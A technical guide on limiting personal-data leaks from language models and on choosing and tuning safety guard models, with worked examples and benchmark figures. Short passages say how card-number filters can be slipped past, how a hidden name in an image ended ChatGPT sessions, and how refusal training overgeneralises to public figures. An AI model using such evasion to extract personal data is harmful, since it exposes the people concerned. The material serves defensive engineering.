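How often a detail appears in the training data does not by itself predict whether a model will memorise it. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), personal data in document headers was among the most frequent text in one dataset but irrelevant to the task. The models memorised it only when the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, was about ten times higher. Extraction rates also differed significantly among seven languages, so anyone adapting a model should test it in every language their customers use.

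### Cleaning the training data

The most direct way to prevent memorisation is scrubbing. The provider runs a detector over the training text and deletes the personal details it finds, or replaces them with a placeholder such as "[PHONE]" or an invented number. Invented details keep the text natural, so the model still learns what a letterhead looks like. In its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), still a draft in July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, suggests that developers avoid websites that structurally contain certain types of data. After collection, developers could filter the text by its syntax and replace some or all real data with synthetic data.

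Scrubbing removes only what the detector finds. If the training text contained 100 million phone numbers and the detector caught 98% of them, two million would remain. A detector set to catch more would also delete helpline numbers, business addresses and the names of historical figures.

Removing duplicates helps with any personal data that remains, because a model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated in its training data. The provider can find identical pages by comparing their hashes, and near-identical ones by comparing the short runs of words they contain. In 2021, Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about ten times less often. But deduplication targets repeated passages, so it can miss a phone number that appears in a thousand otherwise different pages. Providers also deliberately add duplicates back by including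 their best sources several times.

Google DeepMind says it used automated techniques to filter out "certain personal information" for Gemma 4. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* mentions another filter to reduce the risk of "recitation", or repeating training text. Neither document specifies what personal information the company removed, so a developer cannot tell whether it included home addresses or only things like card numbers.

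The report also gives no memorisation rates. Outsiders could attempt Luo's test on the mGPT models because their training text is public, but for Gemma 4 they would have to guess which pages Google used, since its training text is not public. The report strongly encourages developers to follow local privacy law and use privacy-preserving techniques in their applications. Developers should follow that advice and assume the model has memorised some personal data.

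### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any single piece of text, so unlike scrubbing, it doesn't depend on recognising personal data. Ordinary training calculates how each sequence in a batch would change the weights, then applies the average change. Differentially private training first shrinks any sequence's contribution that exceeds a fixed size, then adds random noise to the total. The model can still learn patterns that appear in thousands of sequences, but the noise mostly hides the effect of a phone number that appears in only one.

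The formal guarantee compares two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one sequence is missing from one of them. If M is the training procedure and S is any set of models it might produce, then:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, including the sequence can make any outcome of training at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. The inequality must hold for every such pair of training sets, whichever one contains the sequence. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), together called the privacy budget, give more privacy.

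In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), it was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy budget is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Ignoring δ, someone who studies the weights can raise their odds that a particular sequence was in the training data by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. An initial estimate of 1% could rise to about 7%, and one of 50% to about 88%.

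The guarantee applies to each sequence separately, so it weakens when a person's details appear in several. VaultGemma's training data included some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For a detail in seven sequences, the bound weakens to 7 × 2 = 14, and e^14 is about 1.2 million, which is hardly a limit. Such weak protection is reasonable for facts that many websites report, such as a president's birthday, but it is less reassuring for someone whose address has spread across dozens of gossip forums.

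The team also tested VaultGemma for memorisation, using about a million passages from its training data. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether its next 50 matched the original, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma but found some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy, with lower rates in newer versions. The test compares 50-token passages and would miss a phone number leaked in otherwise different text, so the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence.

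Differential privacy made VaultGemma's quality much lower. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which was trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The first three rows come from Google. The last comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) and gives an average score for how factually accurate the models were when writing about science.

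| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Factual accuracy on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

General knowledge declined most, probably because training can't distinguish an obscure fact from a private one. A medieval battle mentioned on three web pages is statistically much like a person's phone number that appears on three. Some of the gap may instead come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 data and training method. Still, few developers would accept a model that *VaultGemma* compares to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

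Weaker factual knowledge can also create a different privacy problem, because the model may produce more false claims about real people. A false claim that someone has a criminal record can hurt them more than a leaked phone number.

Many developers who adapt a model use differential privacy only for fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than using it in pretraining. This protects the fine-tuning data, such as a company's customer emails, but not the pretraining data. The VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model "private" creates a false sense of security, especially with open weights, because anyone can search the weights for data the model memorised during pretraining.

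### Unlearning

If somebody asks a provider to remove their data after training, the provider can try unlearning. The usual approach is more fine-tuning on two collections of text, one to forget and one to keep, with a loss such as:

loss = L(keep) − λ × L(forget)

L measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. Lowering the loss improves the model's predictions on the text to keep and worsens them on the text to forget. The model still reproduces the data if λ is too low, but setting λ too high may make it forget everyone with the same surname.

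Unlearning requires the provider to know exactly what to remove, so it suits individual complaints better than a general clean-up. It also works poorly for published weights, because anyone who kept the old version can look for names about which the two versions give different answers. A later section covers whether further training restores unlearned data.

### Why refusing personal questions blocks public facts

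A provider could instead train the model to refuse questions about people. But Jain and colleagues found that models trained to refuse some questions also refuse others that resemble them, and questions about private and public people look almost identical, such as "Where did Anna Berg grow up?" and "Where did Angela Merkel grow up?" A model that learns to refuse the first will often refuse the second unless its training data also contains many answered questions about public figures.

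Whether a person is famous also isn't enough to decide whether to block their data. A minister's salary and voting record are public business, but her home address usually isn't. Names aren't unique, so a question about Anna Berg might refer to a senator or a nurse. If the personal data is in a document the user supplied, refusing is usually pointless because the user already has it.

| Request | Sensible reply | Reason |
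|---|---|---|
| "How did the senator vote on the housing bill?" | Answer | It is part of her public role |
| "What is the phone number of the senator's office?" | Answer, preferably after looking it up | She publishes it so that people can call |
| "What is the senator's home address?" | Decline | Her role does not make it public |
| "Which clinic does my colleague Anna Berg go to?" | Decline | It is health information about a private person |
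| "What phone number is on the CV I attached?" | Answer | The user supplied it |

A better training rule therefore combines the type of information with the person's role. The provider can train the model to decline requests for the home addresses, medical details and identity numbers of people who aren't in the conversation, with questions like the answered ones in the table included as near-misses. Even then, the model's refusal only hides memorised data, which stays in the weights.

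### Controlling what reaches the model

The best protection against leaks from documents and tools is to withhold from the model any data that the user isn't allowed to see. When a customer asks the travel chatbot about her booking, the company's software should run the search with her permissions and return only the fields needed for the answer. An instruction such as "never reveal other customers' bookings" is much weaker, because users can try to talk the model out of following it.

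The software can also replace personal details with labels like "[PERSON_1]" before it sends a prompt, then restore them in the reply. This is particularly useful if another company hosts the model. It works less well when the task depends on the details, such as checking whether a name matches a passport.

Some researchers have also tried differential privacy at this stage. *ScoreShield* (2026) protects the similarity scores that help a retrieval system match a question with documents. With Gemma 3 12B and one set of documents, accuracy was 55.5% without the protection and 39.4% with ε = 1, below the study's baseline of 46.4%. Accuracy recovered to 55.0% at ε = 100 and δ = 0.01, but e^100 is so large that the privacy guarantee is meaningless. Ordinary access permissions are more practical for a travel company.

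An application has access to the logged-in customer's identity, which a general filter lacks. Before sending a reply, the travel company's software can look for email addresses, phone numbers and booking references and check that each belongs to this customer or to the company. This is much easier than deciding whether a string of text is personal data.

### Detecting personal data in text

When no such list exists, the application needs a detector. The simplest kind is a pattern rule, which looks for text in a particular format, such as characters followed by "@" and a domain. Pattern rules are fast and predictable, and a developer can see why one matched. They work well for email addresses but poorly for anything without a fixed format.

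A name recogniser is a small model that labels each word according to its context. In "Call May on Tuesday, she is away in May", it should label the first "May" as a person and the second as a date, which a list of first names could not do. It will still make mistakes with names that were rare in its training data, or with text without capital letters.

Newer detection models apply the same idea to more kinds of data. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model from 2026, labels names, addresses, dates, account numbers and passwords in a single pass. OpenAI reports 94% precision and 98% recall on PII-Masking-300k, a public set of synthetic texts. Precision rose to about 97% after OpenAI corrected labeling errors in the test set.

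These scores are good, but even a detector with 98% recall has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of missing at least one personal detail in a document that contains 20, assuming its misses are independent. Synthetic text is also tidier than real emails, which contain typos, nicknames and incomplete addresses. A developer should label a few hundred of the product's own messages and measure precision and recall for each type of data, because the average can be high even when the score for one type, such as addresses, is poor. A later section covers how to set thresholds.

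Many products combine these methods. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, uses patterns, checksums, nearby words and a name recogniser. Microsoft warns in the documentation that the tool isn't guaranteed to find all sensitive data.

### Checking a card number

The formula behind a card number's last digit is called the Luhn check. Nearly all payment cards use it, and it works as follows:

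1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit comes to more than 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

Developers use the dummy number 4111 1111 1111 1111 for testing. The doubled digits are the 4, which becomes 8, and seven of the 1s, which become 2 each, for a sum of 22. The other eight digits are all 1s, which brings the total to 30, so the number passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

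Only one of the ten possible final digits makes the total correct, so one random number in ten passes. Suppose the travel chatbot's replies contain 1,000 random 16-digit numbers, such as parcel or ticket references, and 10 real Visa or Mastercard numbers. About 20% of random 16-digit numbers begin with digits that those two companies use.

| Rule | Other numbers flagged | Real cards flagged | Precision |
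|---|---|---|---|
| Any 16 digits | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 16 digits that pass the Luhn check | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| The same, with a Visa or Mastercard prefix | 20 | 10 | 33% |

The Luhn check removes 90% of the false alarms without missing a real card, but most of the numbers it still flags are not cards. Checking the prefix and looking for nearby words like "expires" both help a lot. The company can also compare the remaining numbers with its own ticket references. However, reference numbers are not random, so if a supplier's references all start with 4 and include a Luhn digit, every one will look like a Visa card.

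The check also makes a filter easy to evade. A card number with one wrong digit always fails the check, so the filter lets it through. A simple rule will also miss a number written in words or split between two messages. These gaps matter little for accidental leaks, but a user who is trying to extract card numbers can ask the model to spell them out.

Other identifiers vary in how much their format reveals:

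| Data | What a program can check | Random strings that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Card number | Luhn digit | 1 in 10 |
| International bank account number (IBAN) | Two check digits | About 1 in 97 |
| US Social Security number | A few combinations that are never issued | About 9 in 10 |
| Name or postal address | No check digit | Not applicable |

A name filter has to rely on context, because no calculation can determine whether "Rose Hill" is a woman, a street or a district of a city. It will therefore make far more mistakes than a filter for bank account numbers. An address filter can use a register to confirm that 12 Mill Lane exists, but not to determine whether the reply refers to someone's home or a pub.

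### The names ChatGPT would not write

At the end of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". Its replies stopped at the name with an error message. Users soon found that other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain and David Faber. OpenAI said that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer", and the name began to work again within days.

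Earlier complaints about false statements probably explain some of the other blocks. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT generated false claims that he had gone to prison for bribery. Turley, an American law professor, had complained that ChatGPT generated a made-up sexual harassment accusation against him. Blocking a name reliably stops false statements about that person and takes minutes to set up, whereas correcting the model could take weeks.

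The block also affected other people with the same names. A teacher with a pupil called David Faber could not use ChatGPT to sort a class list. Users also could not ask about Turley's published legal work. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that an outsider could end a user's session by hiding a faint "David Mayer" in an image.

The names worked normally through OpenAI's API, so the block was in the ChatGPT application, not in the model. An open-weight provider could not have used this method. The case suggests that application developers should block a false claim or a particular detail about a person instead of the name. If a name block is unavoidable in an emergency, it should expire after a few days, and the user should see an explanation instead of an error.

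### When the model itself holds personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. If a model's weights count as personal data because the model has memorised personal details, a company that deploys it may have legal duties for the data in them as well as for its customers' messages.

Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For every person in the training data, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract that person's data directly from the model, and also very unlikely that the data could come out in reply to a query, whether or not the user was trying to get it. Regulators must consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to give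 out personal data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous.

The test is harder for an open-weight model to pass. The EDPB contrasts a model that only employees can use with a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack in unknown ways, and allows regulators to expect different levels of testing. It also says that measures limiting a model's outputs may do nothing to stop someone with access to the model from extracting data directly. An output filter or a trained refusal may therefore help when people query the model, but a provider of open weights needs measures that affect what the model learns. The Opinion lists careful choice of sources, filtering and, "crucially", techniques such as differential privacy.

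According to the Opinion, withstanding known attacks shows only that a model resists those attacks, and a provider that can't document effective measures may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone. Google's one-line description of its filtering for Gemma 4 would be weak evidence, although Google may have given regulators more than it published. Even VaultGemma would not automatically meet the Opinion's standard, because its guarantee covers sequences and the standard concerns people.

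Luo's distinction between memorising and guessing may not help providers much either. The Opinion mentions that people may be able to extract "accurate or inaccurate" personal data, including data that the model inferred statistically and got wrong. A correctly guessed email address could therefore count as extracted personal data if the training data included information about its owner.

If a provider can show that a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, even if the provider trained it on unlawfully collected data. The GDPR still covers any personal data the application collects from its users. If the model isn't anonymous, a company that deploys it should appropriately assess whether the provider broke the law in developing it. This is difficult for a small travel company that has only a model card.

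The Opinion relies on 2014 guidance on anonymity, which the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are meant to replace. The public consultation on the draft ended on 30 October 2026. The draft sets three criteria for anonymity: nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data, or infer information about the person (EDPB, 2026).

The draft follows the EU Court of Justice's ruling in EDPS v SRB, which concerned comments that an EU agency had passed to a consultancy. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same data can now be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. This could help a company that runs a model on a secured server, but it offers less to a provider that publishes weights, because some people who download them will be good at extracting data.

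The UK's Information Commission published its expectations for developers of generative AI on 8 October 2026. According to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, they broadly match the EU's but differ on documentation and sensitive categories of data.

### What card-industry rules require

Card companies set their own rules through the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which binds businesses that store, process or transmit card numbers. Version 4.0.1 has several requirements that affect a chatbot:

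- A screen may show at most the opening digits that identify the card's issuer and the last four digits, unless the viewer has a legitimate business need for more.
- The business must make full card numbers unreadable wherever it stores them, for example by encrypting them.
- It must not keep the card's security code after the payment has been authorised, even in encrypted form.
- It may not use real card numbers in test systems unless it protects those systems to the same standard.

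An output filter can meet the first requirement by masking the middle digits, but it acts too late for the others. If a customer types her card number and security code into the travel chatbot, both may already be in the chat log, the prompt and a monitoring tool before the model responds. The company should run the card check on incoming messages before anything saves them, and remove the security code along with the number.

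Taking payments on a separate page run by a payment company is safer still, because the chatbot then never needs a card number. Some customers will type one anyway, so the input check remains necessary. The developer can test it with 4111 1111 1111 1111, which passes the Luhn check and belongs to nobody. A false alarm might hide a ticket reference and force the customer to find her booking another way, but a miss could leave a usable card number in the company's logs for years.

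## Choosing and tuning filters in the application

The card check works because a short calculation settles most cases, but no calculation can determine whether a joke is racist. For hate speech, sexual content and violence, the travel company therefore needs filters that take account of meaning. These filters are slower and make more mistakes, and to choose one, the company has to decide which mistakes are acceptable in its product.

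### Word lists and patterns

The simplest filter blocks any text that contains a listed phrase or matches a set pattern. It adds almost no delay, gives the same result every time, and lets the developer see what triggered it. OpenAI says in its guide to gpt-oss-safeguard that such rules handle clear-cut cases well but can struggle with satire and coded language.

A list that includes "vermin" would block a user who wants to answer a man who called the user's Muslim neighbours vermin, but it would miss "people like them belong in a zoo". Lists work best for things with a fixed form, such as card numbers, known scam links, or phrases the company never wants in a reply.

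### Guard models with fixed categories

Most current filters derive from Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023. As Lenin, Sangameswaran and S explain in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), it treated moderation as an instruction-following task. The model receives a list of risk categories and a conversation, and labels the user's prompt or the reply. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and Google's ShieldGemma follow the same approach. The first Llama Guard was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on only 13,997 examples, according to *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of guard models. Llama Guard 4, Meta's latest in that comparison, has 12 billion parameters.

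A guard with fixed categories works as soon as a developer installs it, but it works less well when the product's policy is stricter or looser than the one its maker had in mind. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) had people rate 4,000 English prompts and replies on five levels of severity. Everything above the lowest level violated a strict policy, while only the top two levels violated a loose one.

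Qwen3Guard's F1 score on prompts fell from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one, even though the researchers chose a new threshold for each policy. Some of that drop occurred because half the items were violations under the strict policy and only a quarter were under the loose one, and F1 tends to fall when violations are rarer. But on the same items, the score of FlexGuard, which the researchers trained to rate severity from 0 to 100, fell only from 84.0 to 78.3.

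Google's ShieldGemma 2 checks images for sexually explicit, dangerous, and violent or gory content. It could catch violent images, which the Stable Diffusion filter cannot detect. The *ShieldGemma model card* gives F1 scores of 88.6 for sexual content, 93.7 for dangerous content and 85.0 for violence, on Google's internal test sets of about 500 images each.

As in the travel chatbot example, precision would drop in ordinary use, where violations are rarer. In Google's test, 32% of the images were violent, and ShieldGemma 2 detected violence with a precision of 80.3% and a recall of 90.4%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless images. If only 1% of an application's images were violent, the same error rates would give a precision of about 8%, so about eleven out of twelve blocks would be wrong. Precision may be higher for holiday photos, which are probably easier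 to judge than Google's test images, but a developer should measure it before blocking images automatically.

### Guard models that take a written policy

The best-known guard model that reads a policy is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two sizes, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It reasons through the policy before it gives a label.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which each model had to apply several policies to a text at once. An answer counted as correct only if every label was right.

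| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the safety training | 32.5% |

These figures are lower than the models' accuracy on individual policies. A model that applied each of five policies correctly 85% of the time would get all five right on only 44% of texts, if its mistakes were independent. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't convert the results into an error rate for a single policy. The comparison between models still shows that a small model with the right training can match a much larger one at this task.

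Results on two simpler tests were mixed. On a moderation test set that OpenAI released in 2022, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard had F1 scores of 82.9, ahead of gpt-5-thinking's 79.8. On ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot, they scored 79.3 and 79.9, slightly below gpt-5-thinking's 81.0. OpenAI states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. A policy-reading guard therefore makes most sense for a rule that is new or likely to change. Once the rule has settled and the company has collected enough labels, it can train a small classifier to replace the guard.

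NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, from June 2026, has only 4 billion parameters and can also label images. It can use its own fixed categories or a developer's policy, and written reasoning is optional. NVIDIA tested how it handles custom policies on two sets of unusual rules, DynaGuardrail and CoSA, which *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes. DynaGuardrail includes bans on financial and tax advice. CoSA covers settings where the usual safety rules may not apply, such as game development or book publishing.

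NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) reports that the guard scored between 0.84 and 0.91 on DynaGuardrail without reasoning and between 0.72 and 1.00 on CoSA. Reasoning raised its score for game development from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered it for film production from 0.86 to 0.73. The average across CoSA's five settings rose only from 0.82 to 0.83. A developer should therefore test both modes on the product's own policy before accepting the extra text that reasoning generates.

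A model that accepts a policy may not follow it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) argues that models used as safety judges have rigid built-in ideas of what is safe. The models it tested included gpt-oss-safeguard, Llama Guard 4 and an earlier Nemotron guard. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four models that judge the behaviour of AI agents and found that rewording a policy without changing its meaning altered some verdicts. The model least affected under one policy was the most affected under another, so a developer has to repeat the test for each policy.

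Developers can adapt an existing policy instead of writing one from scratch. In March 2026, OpenAI published a set of policies for products that teenagers use, covering graphic violence, graphic sexual content, dangerous challenges and three other risks. OpenAI describes them as a starting point and encourages developers to adapt them (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). It also found that adding more policies to one prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount, so the tutor's developer should compare one combined check with several separate ones.

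### Stopping an answer midway

Most chatbots show a reply as the model writes it. If a filter needs the whole reply, the developer must either hold the reply back until the check is done or let the user read text that the filter may reject seconds later. A token-by-token filter avoids this by scoring the reply after each new token, so the application can stop the reply partway through.

HaloGuard 2.0, an open-weight guard from November 2026 with 0.8 billion parameters, stops a reply if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two in a row score at least 0.70. The first rule can catch a very short harmful answer, and the second catches a reply that drifts into harmful detail.

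Lenin and colleagues found that the first version had learned a shortcut. Nearly 98% of the unsafe replies in its training data were unsafe from the first token, so it could do well by judging the user's question and ignoring the answer. They tested this with 332 pairs of replies. In each pair, both replies answered the same prompt, but one stayed safe and the other became harmful partway through. The guard handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It stopped both replies in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%.

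To correct this, the team wrote about 106,000 new replies in matched safe and unsafe versions, with half of the unsafe ones beginning harmlessly. They trained a copy of the guard on these replies, then averaged its weights with the original's. The average F1 score on six English test sets (macro F1) rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%, from 1,465 to 912.

The 72.8 is the score of the team's own first version, not of the best earlier guard. The table shows the F1 scores Lenin and colleagues report for replies, with the average across all six sets and two of the individual results.

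| Guard | Parameters | Average | SafeRLHF | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 68.9 | 42.5 | 66.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4 billion | 80.2 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20 billion | 80.9 | 63.8 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 4 billion | 83.6 | 69.8 | 79.5 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | 83.6 | 81.7 | 71.9 |

HaloGuard matches a guard five times its size that has the advantage of seeing the whole reply. However, the team based its new training replies partly on the guard's mistakes on these same six test sets. The team screened out copies of the test items and checked its stopping rule on halves of the data not used to choose it, which gave a score of 83.3. Neither step removes the benefit of knowing what kinds of question the tests contain, so HaloGuard would probably score lower on other traffic. Even on these tests, it missed 19.5%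 of unsafe replies and wrongly stopped 14.3% of safe ones.

HaloGuard would also be a poor choice for catching racist jokes. Under its policy, a rude reply is safe unless it gives the user practical help to do harm, so the team left out a test of insults and slurs. F1 scores don't reveal this kind of mismatch, so developers have to read a guard's policy before comparing its results.

Differences of a point or two between guards mean little. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of a guard, they attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the tests and 18.1% to disagreements over policy. Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the tests have the same name. Llama Guard 3 scores 45.2 on SafeRLHF in Lenin and colleagues' comparison but 89.5 on a test of that name in Ding's, presumably because the teams used different versions or labels.

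A guard can also interrupt harmless replies. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, which checks a reply after each sentence. It stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, usually within the first tenth of the text, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones, which is too many for most products. Na set the threshold to catch harm early and notes that a developer could choose a stricter threshold for interrupting replies.

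### How a guard turns text into a score

Before a language model writes a word, it computes a number called a logit for every word it could write next. A higher logit means a likelier word. A guard trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe" has a logit for each, and Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, convert the two into a score:

score = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

If the logit for "unsafe" is 2 and the logit for "safe" is 1, the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. ShieldGemma 2 scores images in the same way, using "Yes" and "No" as the answers to whether an image violates the policy.

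Wang and Li claim that Qwen3Guard doesn't allow this because it writes its verdict as structured text. But Ding and colleagues calculated scores for Qwen3Guard from the logits of the word that gives the verdict. Anyone who runs an open-weight guard can do the same. Commercial moderation services often return only a label or a level, so developers have fewer settings to choose from.

Guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict are much harder to adjust with a threshold. The reasoning usually determines the verdict in advance, and Na found that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. When Na allowed it to flag only 1% of harmless texts, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall. For these guards, the developer should change the written policy instead of the threshold, or ask the guard for several levels of severity and choose which ones to block.

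The names of settings can mislead too. Wang and Li call a threshold of 0.3 "low" and one of 0.7 "high", but they also write that high sensitivity means acting on weaker signs of harm, which requires a lower threshold. A developer who picks "high" from a menu should send a few borderline messages to see whether the filter now blocks more or less.

### Setting the threshold

The maker's default threshold suits the maker's test data, so the travel company needs labelled examples of its own traffic to find a better one. A random sample of customer messages will contain almost nothing disallowed, so the company should collect allowed and disallowed messages separately. It can take the allowed ones at random from its logs. It can find disallowed ones by checking user reports and messages the filter scored highly, and by having staff try to misuse the chatbot. Two people should label each message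 under the written policy and discuss any disagreements.

The company then runs the guard once on every message, saves the scores, and counts the mistakes at each possible threshold. To compare them, it has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false block. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models that moderate content, uses this formula:

cost per message = (1 − π) × F + π × λ × M

Here π is the share of real traffic that the policy disallows, F is the share of allowed messages that the filter blocks, and M is the share of disallowed messages that it misses. λ is the number of false blocks that would be as bad as one miss.

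Suppose the company has labelled 200 disallowed and 1,000 allowed messages, and 1% of its real traffic is disallowed. The last four columns give the results for 100,000 real messages. All the numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Disallowed messages blocked | Allowed messages blocked | Misses | False blocks | Cost if λ = 20 | Cost if λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 190 of 200 | 120 of 1,000 | 50 | 11,880 | 12,880 | 16,880 |
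| 0.4 | 180 of 200 | 40 of 1,000 | 100 | 3,960 | 5,960 | 13,960 |
| 0.6 | 160 of 200 | 10 of 1,000 | 200 | 990 | 4,990 | 20,990 |
| 0.8 | 120 of 200 | 3 of 1,000 | 400 | 297 | 8,297 | 40,297 |

If a miss is as bad as 20 false blocks, the company should choose 0.6. If it is as bad as 100, as it might be in a product for children, 0.4 is better. Nobody can calculate λ from data, so somebody responsible for the product has to choose it. Writing it down at least lets others question the choice.

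Ding and colleagues instead choose the threshold with the highest F1 score on the labelled examples. This is simpler, but F1 doesn't include λ, and the chosen threshold depends on the mix of examples. In the table, F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.6 for the labelled sample. For the real traffic, where disallowed messages are much rarer, F1 is highest at 0.8, and that threshold misses 40% of the disallowed messages.

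Small samples make the extreme rows unreliable. Three false blocks in 1,000 messages are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.9%, so the 297 in the last row could be about 900. The company should also set aside some labelled messages for a final check only, because the threshold that did best on one sample probably did so partly by chance. It needs to repeat the exercise when the policy, the guard or the customers change. It can set thresholds the same way for personal-data detectors that give a score.

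The company can also set two thresholds, as in the Jev study, and send cases that score between them to a person or a slower guard. When Na set aside the half of cases ResponseGuard was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Few companies could afford to review half their traffic, but setting aside a smaller share should help too.

The same cost formula can help a developer choose between guards. In *Safety-Flag*'s comparison of general models used as moderators, Qwen2.5-32B was the best choice in most situations. OLMo-2-7B was better when at most 5% of the content was harmful, and Gemma-2-9B was better only when harmful content was common and missing it had serious consequences. A travel company, which gets little harmful traffic, should therefore look first at how often a guard flags harmless text.

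False alarm rates vary a lot between guards. *Exstill* (2026), from the maker of a competing guard, compares several on public tests in six languages. Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of the harmless content, the maker's own larger guard flagged 9.8%, and gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. Llama Guard 4 also found much less of the harmful content, and its English F1 score was 13 to 15 points below that of the maker's guard. Developers can reduce false alarms from the stricter guards by raising the threshold, if the guard gives usable scores.

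### Languages

Google trained ShieldGemma 2 only on English, and the main version of HaloGuard 2.0 is English-only too. Lenin and colleagues trained another version of HaloGuard 2.0 for 17 languages. Its F1 scores for replies were 87.1 in English, 73.9 in Thai and 64.2 in Hindi, and it missed 4.6% of harmful replies in English but 22.2% in Hindi.

Nemotron 3.5 supports 12 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Thai. However, its human-written training prompts were originally in English, and NVIDIA used Google Translate to produce the other versions. Translated text seldom contains the slurs and code words that native speakers use, so a filter that scores well on translated tests may perform worse in real conversations.

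OpenAI tested the gpt-oss-safeguard models in 14 languages, but it used general knowledge questions in a chat, and it states that the results don't directly measure how well the models classify content. The French results, for example, are not evidence that the models recognise French hate speech. A developer with customers in several languages may also need a separate threshold for each language.

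### Delay and cost

On the same graphics card, the reasoning guard in Na's study took about 10 seconds to judge a reply, while ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds and was slightly more accurate on replies. The reasoning also seemed to contribute little, since the guard's verdict on text changed only 2.5% of the time when Na had it reason again from scratch. The reasoning guard was still slightly more accurate on prompts, mostly on those with images. Na tested only one reasoning guard, with 3 billion parameters, so larger ones may gain more from the extra time.

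Wang and Li report that their guard answers 95% of requests within 275 milliseconds. HaloGuard needs about 22 milliseconds per token for a single reply, but it can check 64 replies at once in nearly the same time, or 0.37 milliseconds each. Because it checks one token while the chatbot writes the next, it delays the user only if it is slower than the chatbot. A developer who can't risk showing even a few harmful words still has to hold back a short stretch of text.

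OpenAI keeps costs down internally by running small, fast classifiers first and using its reasoning model only on the content they flag. The small classifiers need high recall, because the reasoning model never checks what they miss. In some cases, OpenAI also lets the conversation continue while the slower check runs, and steps in if it finds a problem. This would suit a travel chatbot, where a bad reply that disappears after a few seconds does limited damage, but not an image generator that might produce NCII.

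### Filters that hosts switch on by default

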